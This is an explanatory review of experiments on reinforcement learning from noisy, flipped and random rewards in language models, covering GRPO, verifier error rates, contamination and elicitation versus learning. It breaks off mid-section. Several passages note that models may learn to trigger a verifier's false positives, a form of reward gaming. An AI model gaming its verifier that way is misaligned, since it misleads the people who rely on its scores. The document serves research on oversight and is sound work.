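# Experiments that could test reinforcement learning from noisy rewards on tasks beyond a model's pretraining competence

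## The question: does tolerance of wrong rewards extend to tasks a model cannot yet do?

A large language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge corpus. Developers then usually train it further by reinforcement learning. For reasoning tasks, they commonly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model samples answers to a problem, a verifier scores each one right or wrong, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The verifier may be an answer key, a suite of software tests, another model acting as judge, or a person.

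RLVR often works despite verifiers' mistakes. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of their training questions, and the model kept nearly all of its gain in mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) includes this result in its survey of 58 studies. But the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 surveyed studies that train a model, 44 use one from Alibaba's Qwen family, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Several Qwen models had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics before reinforcement learning. These results leave open what happens when the training has to supply an ability that pretraining did not.

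### One training step

Most RLVR experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm of *DeepSeekMath* (2024), or a close variant. Suppose the model samples eight answers to one prompt and two of them are correct. The verifier gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. GRPO then computes an "advantage" for each answer by comparing its reward with those of its own group:

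Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes answers with positive values more probable and those with negative values less probable, in proportion to these values. Practical versions also "clip" the update to limit how far one step can move the model.

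| Rewarded answers out of 8 | Advantage of each rewarded answer | Advantage of each unrewarded answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

If all eight rewards are the same, each one equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no gradient. A model that solves a task with probability p produces a group of G identical rewards with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) puts the share of such groups at 44 per cent for groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of about 215,000 problems with measured solve rates. Some training recipes, including *DAPO* (2025), discard these groups and sample more.

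The row with one rewarded answer matters most for hard tasks. A rare success gets a large push, as it should. But if all eight answers are wrong and the verifier accepts one by mistake, that wrong answer gets +2.65, a bigger push than either correct answer received in the first example.

### Wrong rewards

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that receive a reward. The false negative rate is the share of right answers that do not. Youden's index, J, combines them:

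J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for a useless one, and negative for one that rewards wrong answers more than right ones on average. It also equals the average reward for a right answer minus the average reward for a wrong one. When experimenters reverse every binary reward with the same probability, the flip rate f, both error rates equal f and J is 1 − 2f. For example, a flip rate of 40 per cent gives a J of 0.2.

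J does not depend on how good the model is, but the share of rewarded answers that are correct does. If a verifier rejects 10 per cent of correct answers and rewards 10 per cent of wrong ones, J is 0.8. When the model is right half the time, 90 per cent of the rewarded answers are correct. When it is right 1 per cent of the time, 1,000 answers include 10 correct ones, of which the verifier rewards 9, and 990 wrong ones, of which it rewards 99, so about 92 per cent of the rewards go to wrong answers.

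The pattern of the errors matters as well as their rate. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, define random error as error that is independent of the prompt and the answer, given whether the answer is correct. Systematic error depends on some property of the prompt or the answer. For example, a verifier might accept any answer that contains a certain keyword, or reject correct answers in an unusual format. Random error rates stay constant during training, but systematic error rates can change because the model may learn to trigger the false positives or avoid the false negatives. A J measured at the start of training may therefore not hold at the end. A wrong entry in an answer key also causes systematic error, because the verifier rejects the right answer to that question and accepts one particular wrong answer every time the question comes up.

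Random flips can be applied to each answer's reward separately or to all the rewards for a prompt together. In the example above, a whole-prompt flip rewards the six wrong answers and not the two right ones, so the advantages become +0.58 and −1.73, the original values with their signs reversed. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) conclude in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that if whole-prompt flips occur with probability f, the average advantage is (1 − 2f) times the clean one, so it keeps the right sign when f is below 50 per cent. Single-answer flips instead scramble the ranking within the group. On a set of Python problems with 10 per cent noise, the best validation score of their Qwen3 8B model was 0.891 with whole-prompt flips and 0.864 with single-answer flips, compared with 0.900 with clean rewards. The 0.864 comes from only two runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

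The distinction between whole-prompt and single-answer flips matters more on tasks the model fails. If all eight answers are wrong, a whole-prompt flip rewards them all equally, so the group produces no update. If each answer's reward is instead flipped independently with 10 per cent probability, about 57 per cent of such groups produce an update, and every one of those updates reinforces a wrong answer. The updates cancel out on average because the flips are random, but each one still changes the model. An experiment that uses only whole-prompt flips therefore reveals little about noise on tasks the model never solves.

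### What counts as already being able to do a task

The base success rate is the probability that the model, before reinforcement learning, solves a given task in one try. A related measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a task with a known success rate p it is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Experimenters do not know p, however, and putting the observed success rate into that formula gives an estimate that is too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) points out. The unbiased method is to draw n answers, with n at least k, count the c correct ones and compute

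pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one. With 2 correct answers out of 16, the unbiased estimate of pass@8 is 77 per cent, and the naive formula gives 66.

These measures help to separate elicitation from learning. Elicitation makes a model use an ability it already has more often or more reliably, while learning gives it an ability that no amount of elicitation would have revealed. No experiment can apply that definition of learning directly, because nobody can try every form of elicitation. Checking whether the correct answer had zero probability does not help either, since a language model gives almost any string of text some probability above zero. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*,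 propose "accessible support" as a practical substitute, meaning the behaviours a model can produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and optimisation. An experiment could fix this budget in advance, for example at 10,000 samples per task, several prompts with worked examples and a short fine-tuning run, and count success as learning only on tasks where all of these had failed. Because the result always depends on the budget, a report of "new" abilities that omits it is hard to interpret.

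The hard case is a skill that the model has but shows only once in ten thousand samples. Its pass@16 is 0.16 per cent, so a test with 16 samples will almost certainly record the task as unsolved. The chance of seeing the skill is still below 10 per cent with 1,000 samples, and reaching 95 per cent takes about 30,000. The formula in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) implies that a GRPO trainer must draw about 10,000 answers on average to get a group with both a success and a failure.

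That takes a lot of compute but is feasible. A run of 500 steps, with 128 such prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, samples 512,000 answers, of which about 51 will be correct. With a perfect verifier, each correct answer gets an advantage of +2.65, and the success rate may start to climb. This looks just like a model learning something new, and Li and Liu warn that people easily misread such cases as creation. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about supervised fine-tuning, where a latent ability and an absent one can produce identical scores before training.

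Two things further blur the line between tasks a model can and cannot do. If a task has four steps and the model gets each right one time in ten, independently, it also solves the task one time in ten thousand, and it is debatable whether a model that learns to chain steps it knows has learned anything new. And if the answer is a whole number below 1,000, blind guessing finds it about once in a thousand tries, so a success at high k need not reflect any skill. Many experiments leave out tasks with such low success rates. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sampled 16 answers to every problem before training and kept only the problems with between 1 and 15 correct. This is sensible because the other problems give little or no gradient, but it removes the tasks at issue here.

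### The random-reward control

To estimate how much of a gain is elicitation, researchers can train the same model on the same prompts with rewards that carry no information about correctness, such as coin tosses. If accuracy still rises, the model did not learn the answers from the verifier. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that independent random rewards pass on no information about correctness, provided that nobody uses correctness to decide when to stop training or which checkpoint to keep, for example by picking the one with the best test score.

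Subtracting the random-reward gain from the true-reward gain gives at best an upper bound on learning. Random rewards capture only the elicitation that needs no feedback, so their gain is a lower bound on elicitation. Mao and colleagues trained successive checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model, on generated arithmetic problems. At the end of ordinary pretraining, the model solved 2.5 per cent of them. True rewards added 79.5 points on average and random rewards only 4.3. But the model already produced some correct answers, and true rewards may simply have amplified them.

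The control is also so noisy that a single random-reward run is nearly worthless as a baseline. Across the twelve checkpoints from a slightly later stage of OLMo-2's training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. Four of the eight runs at the checkpoint with the largest gain produced most of it.

Researchers also disagree about what explains the random-reward gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes it, in Qwen2.5, to the retrieval of stored answers. If so, the random-reward control partly measures contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in the pretraining data. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead describes clipped updates under random rewards as mainly changing the model's entropy, or how widely its outputs vary. Contamination cannot explain all of the gain, since Mao and colleagues found gains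 on freshly generated problems. Under either explanation, subtracting the random-reward gain from the true-reward gain assumes, without any guarantee, that the side effects of random rewards are equally present in the true-reward run and simply add to its other effects.

### Two hypotheses

On the first hypothesis, models tolerate noise because the reward only has to make behaviour they already have more likely. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of this, in which even incorrect rewards can activate a strong existing ability but unfamiliar tasks demand much more. If this is right, the damage from a given J should grow as the base success rate falls, and robustness on familiar mathematics would be a poor guide to robustness on other tasks.

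On the second view, noise is tolerable whenever J is above zero, whatever the model knew before. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) makes this claim using a mathematical model of GRPO, which implies that noise changes how fast a model learns but not what it eventually learns. When J is above zero, a right answer earns a reward more often than a wrong one does, so the errors average out over enough samples. The paper does require that the model sometimes succeed, because an update cannot amplify an answer that never appears.

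Both hypotheses predict that a model will tolerate wrong rewards on familiar tasks. Both also predict failure on a task with a success rate of exactly zero, at least when the model trains on that task alone, and even a perfect verifier would fail there. Their predictions differ when success is rare but possible, and the second hypothesis is hard to test in that range. If the verifier in the run with 51 correct answers among 512,000 had a 10 per cent random error rate on single answers, J would still be high, at 0.8, but the verifier would reward about 46 correct answers and 51,000 wrong ones. The second hypothesis still predicts that training will eventually favour the correct answers, but if the run stops before then, the result will look like support for the first. A fair test therefore needs a comparison run with clean rewards from the same starting point, and enough training to distinguish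 slow progress from none.

The answer matters for oversight, which means keeping AI systems' behaviour in line with what people intend. Experts can check only a few of a model's outputs, so most rewards on difficult work must come from cheaper, less reliable verifiers. Rahman and colleagues note that good reward signals become harder to build as models grow more capable, and that labels may be noisy or missing. The hardest tasks are also the ones where a model is most likely to need teaching. If the first hypothesis holds, weak supervision helps least on those tasks, and developers should reserve their scarce expert checks for tasks the model cannot yet do. If the second holds, a mediocre verifier with random errors and a J above zero is good enough, given enough computation. The most direct way to test this is with sandwiching experiments, which train a model under weak supervision and have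 experts establish the truth afterwards.

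## Flipped rewards on familiar mathematics

The result with 40 per cent of rewards reversed comes from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025). They trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, on 57,000 mathematics problems, with an answer key as the verifier. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO that compares each reward with the prediction of a second network, the critic, rather than with the rest of its group. In the noisy runs, they picked each question with a probability between 10 and 50 per cent and reversed the rewards of all four sampled answers to it.

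On MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, the model's accuracy started near 5 per cent and peaked at 75.85 per cent with clean rewards and 72.02 per cent with 40 per cent of rewards flipped. Training failed with 50 per cent flipped, where J is zero. The curves for AIME 2024, a harder mathematics contest, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, looked similar but fluctuated more, and the run with 20 per cent flips peaked above the clean one. These peaks are the highest points on test curves, so they include some luck.

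The curves cover 150 steps with a batch size of 128, so they include at most 19,200 questions. Probably no question was repeated, so the model had little chance to memorise a wrong answer. The model improved at something that many questions share, such as reasoning, or simply finishing the answer and putting it in the expected place.

When all four of the model's answers to a question are wrong, flipping the rewards for the whole prompt has no effect in GRPO, but it does in PPO. The critic predicts a low reward, the wrong answers all get a high one, and the update reinforces them. So these runs included misdirected updates on failed questions, but Lv and colleagues do not break down their results by how hard each question was for the model at the start.

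Lv and colleagues next dropped the answer key. They collected 40 phrases, such as "we know that" and "first I need to", that appeared often in the outputs of the model trained on clean rewards. Each phrase in an answer added 0.025 to the reward, with a penalty for repetition. Accuracy peaked at 70.21 per cent, then declined as the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly activates reasoning that the model learned in pretraining. The phrase list came from a run with a correct answer key, so the reward was not wholly independent of correctness, although 40 stock phrases cannot teach much mathematics.

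### What a start near 5 per cent means

The rise from 5 to 72 per cent may overstate how much mathematics the model learned. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the same model at 41.6 per cent on the same benchmark before training, with no added prompt. Lv and colleagues' checker read the answer from a box that their prompt asked for. A base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, may solve the problem but put the answer elsewhere or fail to stop, and the checker then counts it as wrong.

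If 41.6 per cent is the better estimate of the model's initial accuracy, the gain shrinks to about 34 points with clean rewards and 30 points when 40 per cent of the rewards are flipped. The noisy run still achieves most of the gain seen with clean rewards. But the model could already solve a large share of the problems before training, and much of the apparent improvement came from changes in how it presented its answers.

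Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a sibling model specialised in mathematics, is just as sensitive to its prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to Shao and colleagues' work, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved its MATH-500 score by 19.4 per cent over Qwen's default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised evaluations and found discrepancies. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt. That is a sensible minimum, since worked examples take almost no effort to add and involve no training.

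Lv and colleagues found much less noise tolerance in Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta. It did worse than the Qwen models even with clean rewards, and its MATH-500 accuracy dropped to zero when 30 per cent of rewards were flipped. They conclude that noise tolerance holds mainly for models with strong reasoning abilities, as the first hypothesis predicts. Gupta and Joshi point out that J is still 0.4 at this flip rate, which predicts only slower learning. But a score of exactly zero looks more like a run that broke down than one that learned slowly. Llama and Qwen also differ in much more than their base success rates. Lv and colleagues did not investigate further, because they consider models without basic reasoning abilities unlikely to be useful in practice.

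Another of their experiments comes closer to testing a task beyond the model's initial abilities. They trained on HelpSteer3, a collection of open-ended requests for help, using learned reward models that agreed with human preferences 85, 75 or 65 per cent of the time. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the 85 per cent reward model gave a net win rate only 4 points better than the 75 per cent one, but 25 points better than the 65 per cent one. The smaller Qwen-2.5-3B, which had tolerated 40 per cent flipped rewards in mathematics, failed here. Its answers grew longer and then collapsed to a few tokens. Lv and colleagues note that other researchers saw the same pattern when training a model on tasks beyond its initial abilities. Adding a small reward for reasoning phrases prevented the collapse. Perfect rewards do not exist for this task, so there is no error-free run to compare against, and nobody can tell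 how much of the failure came from reward errors.

### Random rewards

Shao and colleagues went further and removed the information from the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, sampling 16 answers per prompt, and compared several rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
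| The answer the original model gave most often in 64 samples | 27.1 |
| An answer that matched a supposedly wrong label | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from true rewards. They barely improved Llama and OLMo models and made some worse. The gap between true and false rewards was also clearer on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than all the models tested. The alternatives to true rewards changed accuracy there by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

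Shao and colleagues trace much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before reinforcement learning, 65 per cent of its answers contained code, although the model had no way to run it. Those answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time, against 28.0 per cent for the others. Random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6 per cent. Making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python" achieved much of the same improvement without training, raising accuracy from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent. The same opening cut the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent. The random rewards elicited an ability that Qwen already had, which is why the result does not carry over to other models.

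Shao and colleagues attribute the strengthening of existing habits under random rewards to clipping. Random rewards give every answer an average advantage of zero, so without clipping the updates would cancel out over time. With a clipping threshold of 0.2, however, an update stops raising a token's probability once that probability reaches 1.2 times its value at the time of sampling. A token that started at 2 per cent reaches this limit at 2.4 per cent, after which only updates that lower its probability have an effect. For a token that started at 85 per cent, the limit is 102 per cent, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore limits increases for rare choices but not for common ones, and the model drifts towards what it already does most.

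When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave reliable gains. This result is hard to interpret, because two of their three methods for removing clipping also changed the batch sizes, which cut the number of updates by a factor of eight. The third method only switched clipping off, but it made training so erratic that some runs still improved a great deal.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* rejects the clipping explanation. In a closely matched setup, clipping affected no more than 0.2 per cent of tokens, and runs often improved without it and sometimes got worse with it. The paper proposes that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems. Without clipping, a Llama model previously trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before its training broke down. The smaller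 Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not gain in the same way. Qwen2.5-Math-7B made no real progress when trained on problems from past AIME contests, which are harder.

The theory behind this second explanation is less convincing than the experiments. Suppose n of G sampled answers are correct. Before division by the standard deviation, clean rewards give those answers a total advantage of n(G − n)/G, and random rewards remove exactly that much on average. With 16 answers, the expected reduction is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when either 2 or 14 are. The formula helps to explain why the curves fluctuate most for models near 50 per cent, but not why accuracy should rise, since random rewards remove the entire average signal in every case.

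Gupta and Joshi treat the dispute as open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. The dispute matters less for whether random rewards teach a model anything new, because under either explanation, and also if the model had seen the test problems, the rewards bring out something already there. Mao and colleagues found that the training questions don't even have to make sense. They trained an OLMo-2 checkpoint with random rewards on strings of random tokens, and its final accuracy depended sharply on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the string.

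### Labels that really are wrong

Zhu and Kang (2026) found in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that many of the supposedly wrong labels behind the 24.1-point gain were correct. That gain seems the most striking of all, since wrong labels should teach errors. Shao and colleagues had built the set from the model's own answers, keeping those that did not match the answer key. But some problems have several valid answers, and the matching software missed some correct answers in unusual formats. In a first sample of 20 labels, 8 were correct. Zhu and Kang rechecked the whole set with GPT-5 Pro, matching software and a second model as judge, and removed 16.4 per cent of it. They found no errors by the judge in a final sample of 100, which puts the judge's error rate below about 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

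They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems, all with wrong labels. Compared with training on clean labels, accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another contest. Training on wrong labels did no better than rewarding any boxed answer. As the share of wrong labels rose from 10 to 100 per cent, the accuracy loss grew steadily from 1.5 to 9.8 points. At 50 per cent, five modified algorithms, including some designed to correct for noise, did not recover the lost accuracy.

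Even so, the model trained entirely on wrong labels beat the original model when each had one try. An answer key with only wrong entries has a negative J, so the theory based on J predicts that accuracy will fall. Accuracy rose instead, which is further evidence that much of the improvement on these benchmarks does not depend on correct answers.

The result reversed when the model had several attempts at each problem. For k above 1, its pass@k was up to 6.1 points lower than the original model's. Training on clean labels gave the highest pass@k in the comparison. Zhu and Kang suggest that wrong labels reinforce mistakes the model was already inclined to make. These labels came from the model's own errors, so it could match them easily, and its average reward was 149 per cent higher than with clean labels.

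Zhu and Kang also tried random labels, such as a whole number between 1 and 1,000 chosen without regard to the problem. This left accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the original model's. The result is consistent with the coin-toss result, because a coin toss rewards half of all answers, right or wrong, while a random answer key rewards almost none and occasionally reinforces a wrong guess. Their learning rate was also ten times that of Shao and colleagues, which may have made the damage worse.

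They present their paper as a rebuttal of the claim that noise is harmless, and their results with fully wrong labels do rebut it. At moderate noise rates, the papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Lv and colleagues' model lost 3.8 points on MATH-500 with 40 per cent of rewards flipped, and Zhu and Kang's lost a little over 3 with half the labels wrong. The models, algorithms and kinds of noise all differ, so the similar losses may be a coincidence, but neither model collapsed.

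Zhu and Kang's stronger objection is that real verifiers' errors are often systematic rather than random, and a wrong entry in an answer key may be one that a model is likely to produce. They tested this on BIRD, a collection of questions in ordinary language that a model must turn into database queries. They checked 600 of its training examples by hand and had to correct 372. Across five models, training on the original version gave accuracy 5 to 12 points lower than training on the corrected one. This experiment uses the most realistic errors of any here.

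### Code, science questions and written advice

Plesner and colleagues varied the structure of the noise while holding its rate constant. They trained on 374 basic Python problems and validated on 90 others, with scores that roughly measure the share of unit tests passed. Qwen3 8B scored 0.487 before training and averaged 0.890 late in training with clean rewards. Flipping the rewards for whole prompts at rates up to 20 per cent kept the average within 1 point of the clean result, and a rate of 30 per cent lowered it by about 2 points. Performance fell substantially at 40 per cent. The uncertainty is wider than these differences. At 20 per cent, the 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

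With 40 per cent of rewards flipped, the best pass@1 was 0.756, against 0.814 with clean rewards, while pass@16 matched the clean run. The model could still solve as many problems in 16 tries, but it solved them less reliably. This is the opposite of what Zhu and Kang's wrong labels did to pass@k. One likely reason is that Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a problem came up, so the errors on any one problem tended to cancel out, whereas a wrong label never changes.

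The gap between single-answer and whole-prompt flips at 10 per cent noise also appeared in GLM4 9B, a model from another developer. Its best score was 0.866 with single-answer flips and 0.900 with whole-prompt flips, though the single-answer figure comes from one run. Lv and colleagues had avoided single-answer flips because they believed these only make rewards sparser and hardly affect the final result, but they report no run that tests this. J is 0.8 in both conditions, so J alone does not determine a model's performance at the end of a limited run. Most published evidence of high tolerance, including the 40 per cent result, uses whole-prompt flips, the milder kind.

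The same experiments weaken the case that Llama is unusually fragile. With 10 per cent whole-prompt flips, Llama 3.1 8B reached a best score of 0.651 on the Python problems, compared with 0.658 on clean rewards. This is again a single run, and its flip rate was a third of the rate that ruined the mathematics training.

Plesner and colleagues also ran a small test outside code, on GPQA. Clean training raised Qwen3 8B's best score from 0.540 to 0.600, and training with 30 per cent of rewards flipped raised it to 0.603. The gain from clean training was too small for the comparison to show much about tolerance to noise. Replacing the unit tests with a judging model had larger effects. On the Python problems, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge.

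In many professional fields, a judging model is the only affordable verifier. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to answer medical, legal and financial questions. A judging model decided which weighted criteria each answer met. The researchers compared the judges' verdicts with those of three leading models, which also scored the trained Qwen3 models.

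Judges that agreed more closely with the reference models did not always train better models. GPT oss 20B agreed more closely than Grok 4.20, but on one medical test an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.37 when trained with GPT oss 20B as judge and 0.46 when trained with Grok 4.20. Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive judge, came within 1 point of the best alternative on average and cut the estimated cost of grading by 98.8 per cent relative to the reference models. An even cheaper judge had an average gap of 2.7 points and a gap of 6.2 points on one of the medical tests.

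The weakest judge in this group, LFM2 24B, is the most informative for tasks a model finds difficult. Its agreement score (F1) on the hard medical questions was 0.54. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with it still improved on those questions, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model ended well below its starting score. This fits the idea that weaker models tolerate less noise, but the two models also differ in size and in the answers the judge assessed. No run used the reference models as the training verifier, so the study cannot show how much any judge's errors reduced performance. Language models also did the final scoring, so shared biases could hide some of the harm to performance.

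Gupta and Joshi find that the kind of error explains most of the apparent conflicts in the literature. Random errors mostly slow learning, consistently wrong labels gradually lower accuracy, and false positives that a model can learn to trigger may cause a collapse. But in one surveyed study, which used a fixed training budget, a penalty for moving away from the original model and no clipping, random, independent flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Gupta and Joshi also warn that several central results rest on a single run and that few of the trained models exceed 32 billion parameters. Nearly all the training studies use Qwen models, so even a pattern that recurs across many papers may partly reflect how one company prepares its models.

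### Elicitation or learning?

These experiments show that a model which already solves a good share of its tasks can keep most of its gain when many rewards are randomly wrong. They do not show how much of that gain is learning and how much is elicitation. Lv and colleagues' runs give two very different estimates. Their run with 50 per cent of rewards flipped is in effect a random-reward control. It failed, so subtracting its result from the clean run's leaves nearly all of the 71-point rise as possible learning. Another run rewarded stock phrases without checking answers, and subtracting its peak leaves 5.6 points. A control gives only a lower bound on elicitation, so a small gain in a control run may mean that there was little to elicit or that the control was bad at eliciting it.

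Zhu and Kang's pass@k results are the best hint that training taught the model something new, because clean labels increased the number of problems it could solve in several tries. But amplifying a rare skill would produce the same increase. A better prompt might have done so too, since one sentence about Python in the prompt raised the same model's score by 15 points.

The starting scores are the more basic obstacle. Qwen-2.5-7B started at 41.6 per cent on a fairer measurement, Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 49.4, and Qwen3 8B at 48.7 on code and 54.0 on science questions. Some problems were surely beyond each model, but the results are averages over all of them. An average can rise a long way through gains on problems the model could already sometimes solve, even if noise stops the model from learning anything on the rest.

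## Tasks generated to be absent from pretraining data

A model is very unlikely to have memorized the answer to a problem that a program has just generated. If random rewards still raise accuracy on such problems, something other than contamination must be the cause. Several groups have run this test since 2025, with conflicting results. One difficulty is that a new problem may not require a new skill. For example, a model that has practised multiplication can apply the same method to two six-digit numbers that perhaps nobody has multiplied before.

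### Testing whether a model has seen the problems

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Mingqi Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models had memorised benchmark problems by giving them only the beginning of each one. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6 per cent of cases and gave the right final answer in 53.6 per cent. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On a version of LiveMathBench released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0 and 2 per cent.

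The choice of 60 per cent matters. Given 80 per cent of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 5 of the 30 problems from AIME 2025, which it cannot have seen, and Llama completed 3. They probably succeeded because contest problems often end in stock phrases. Given 60 per cent, neither model completed any.

Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B, the model in Lv and colleagues' flipped-reward runs, completed 21.2 per cent of the problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* repeated the test on newer and rival models and found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo-2. *Exploration vs Exploitation* notes that the training data for Qwen2.5-Math drew on MATH, the collection that MATH-500 comes from. This is a possible explanation for the completions, but it does not establish that the training data included the 500 test problems.

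The test is better at finding contamination than at ruling it out. A model may have been trained on a paraphrase or translation of a problem and still be unable to recite the original. Even when contamination is clear, it may not be the reason random rewards work.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* tries to connect the gains from wrong rewards to memorized answers. After Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on such rewards, the MATH-500 answers became more predictable to the model, but the full text became less so. The paper traces the retrieval of answers to a few middle layers, where strengthening or weakening certain neurons raised or lowered scores on contaminated benchmarks. But it counts every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes part of the conclusion. LiveMathBench scores also rose slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards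 were correct, incorrect or random. The paper suggests that better formatting or latent ability, rather than memory, may explain those gains.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's sensitivity to its prompt could also explain much of the gain on MATH-500. Mingqi Wu and colleagues found that the untrained model solved 50.6 per cent of the problems with its official chat template and 72.2 per cent without it. The second score is slightly higher than the one Shao and colleagues' model reached after training with random rewards.

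### RandomCalculation

To get problems that no corpus contains, Mingqi Wu and colleagues wrote a generator called RandomCalculation. It starts from whole numbers between 0 and 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes of them. To build an expression with i steps, it takes one expression with j steps and another with i − 1 − j, then joins them by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. They generated 1,000 problems at each length from 1 to 20 steps. One five-step problem is

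45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81² = 8586.00036544592

A model will almost never match every digit of such an answer, so ordinary right-or-wrong rewards would nearly all be zero and training would have nothing to work with. Mingqi Wu and colleagues therefore used a graded reward:

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct one and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the example, the correct answer, 8586, gets a reward of 0.9998, while 8600 gets 0.499 and 9000 gets 0.476. A model can therefore get nearly half the reward with a rough estimate. The published training curves plot this reward, so an average of 0.5 could mean that half the answers are exact or that all of them are roughly right.

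Mingqi Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step problems, with 300 more held out at each length. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and ended above the best of 16 samples from its original version. With random rewards, training was unstable, and the model made at most small gains on five-step problems and almost none on ten-step problems. Inverted rewards, which are highest for the worst answers, quickly ruined its performance. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct did not beat its own original best of 16 even with correct rewards.

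The RandomCalculation paper concludes that contamination, rather than strong mathematical ability, is the main cause of the random-reward gains on MATH-500, but its experiment does not separate the two explanations. RandomCalculation removes contamination, but it is also a different and often harder task, on which Qwen's accuracy falls as the number of steps grows. If random rewards work because of existing ability, they should also fail on the long problems. The reward changed too, since the correct one was graded and the random one was a coin toss.

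The paper also compares the model's outputs before and after training with random rewards, as further evidence of memory. The overlap in wording (ROUGE-L) was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on five-step calculations. But a model might also keep its wording on problems it solves by a well-practised method.

The results do support the narrower claim that Qwen2.5-Math-7B needed informative rewards to improve reliably at long calculations. Beating the best of 16 samples does not show that the model learned a new ability, because 16 is a small number of samples. Mingqi Wu and colleagues describe the improvement as a transfer of single-step arithmetic skill to longer problems.

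### Competence instead of contamination

Haoze Wu and colleagues, whose *Mirage or Method?* appeared a month later, argue that competence decides whether a model tolerates bad rewards. They measured competence with pass@k and contamination with the partial-prompt test, then sorted pairs of models and tasks into three groups:

- **Competent, possibly contaminated:** Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics.
- **Competent, no sign of contamination:** Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Operation and Counterfactual puzzles from KOR-Bench, a reasoning benchmark.
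- **Not competent, no sign of contamination:** Llama on mathematics, and both models on the remaining logic tasks. These include SynLogic, which has 35 types of generated puzzle, and BBH, a mixed set of multi-step reasoning tasks.

Neither model completed a single KOR-Bench prompt exactly, even with 80 per cent of the text. Haoze Wu and colleagues then trained each model for 300 steps with several kinds of reward. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

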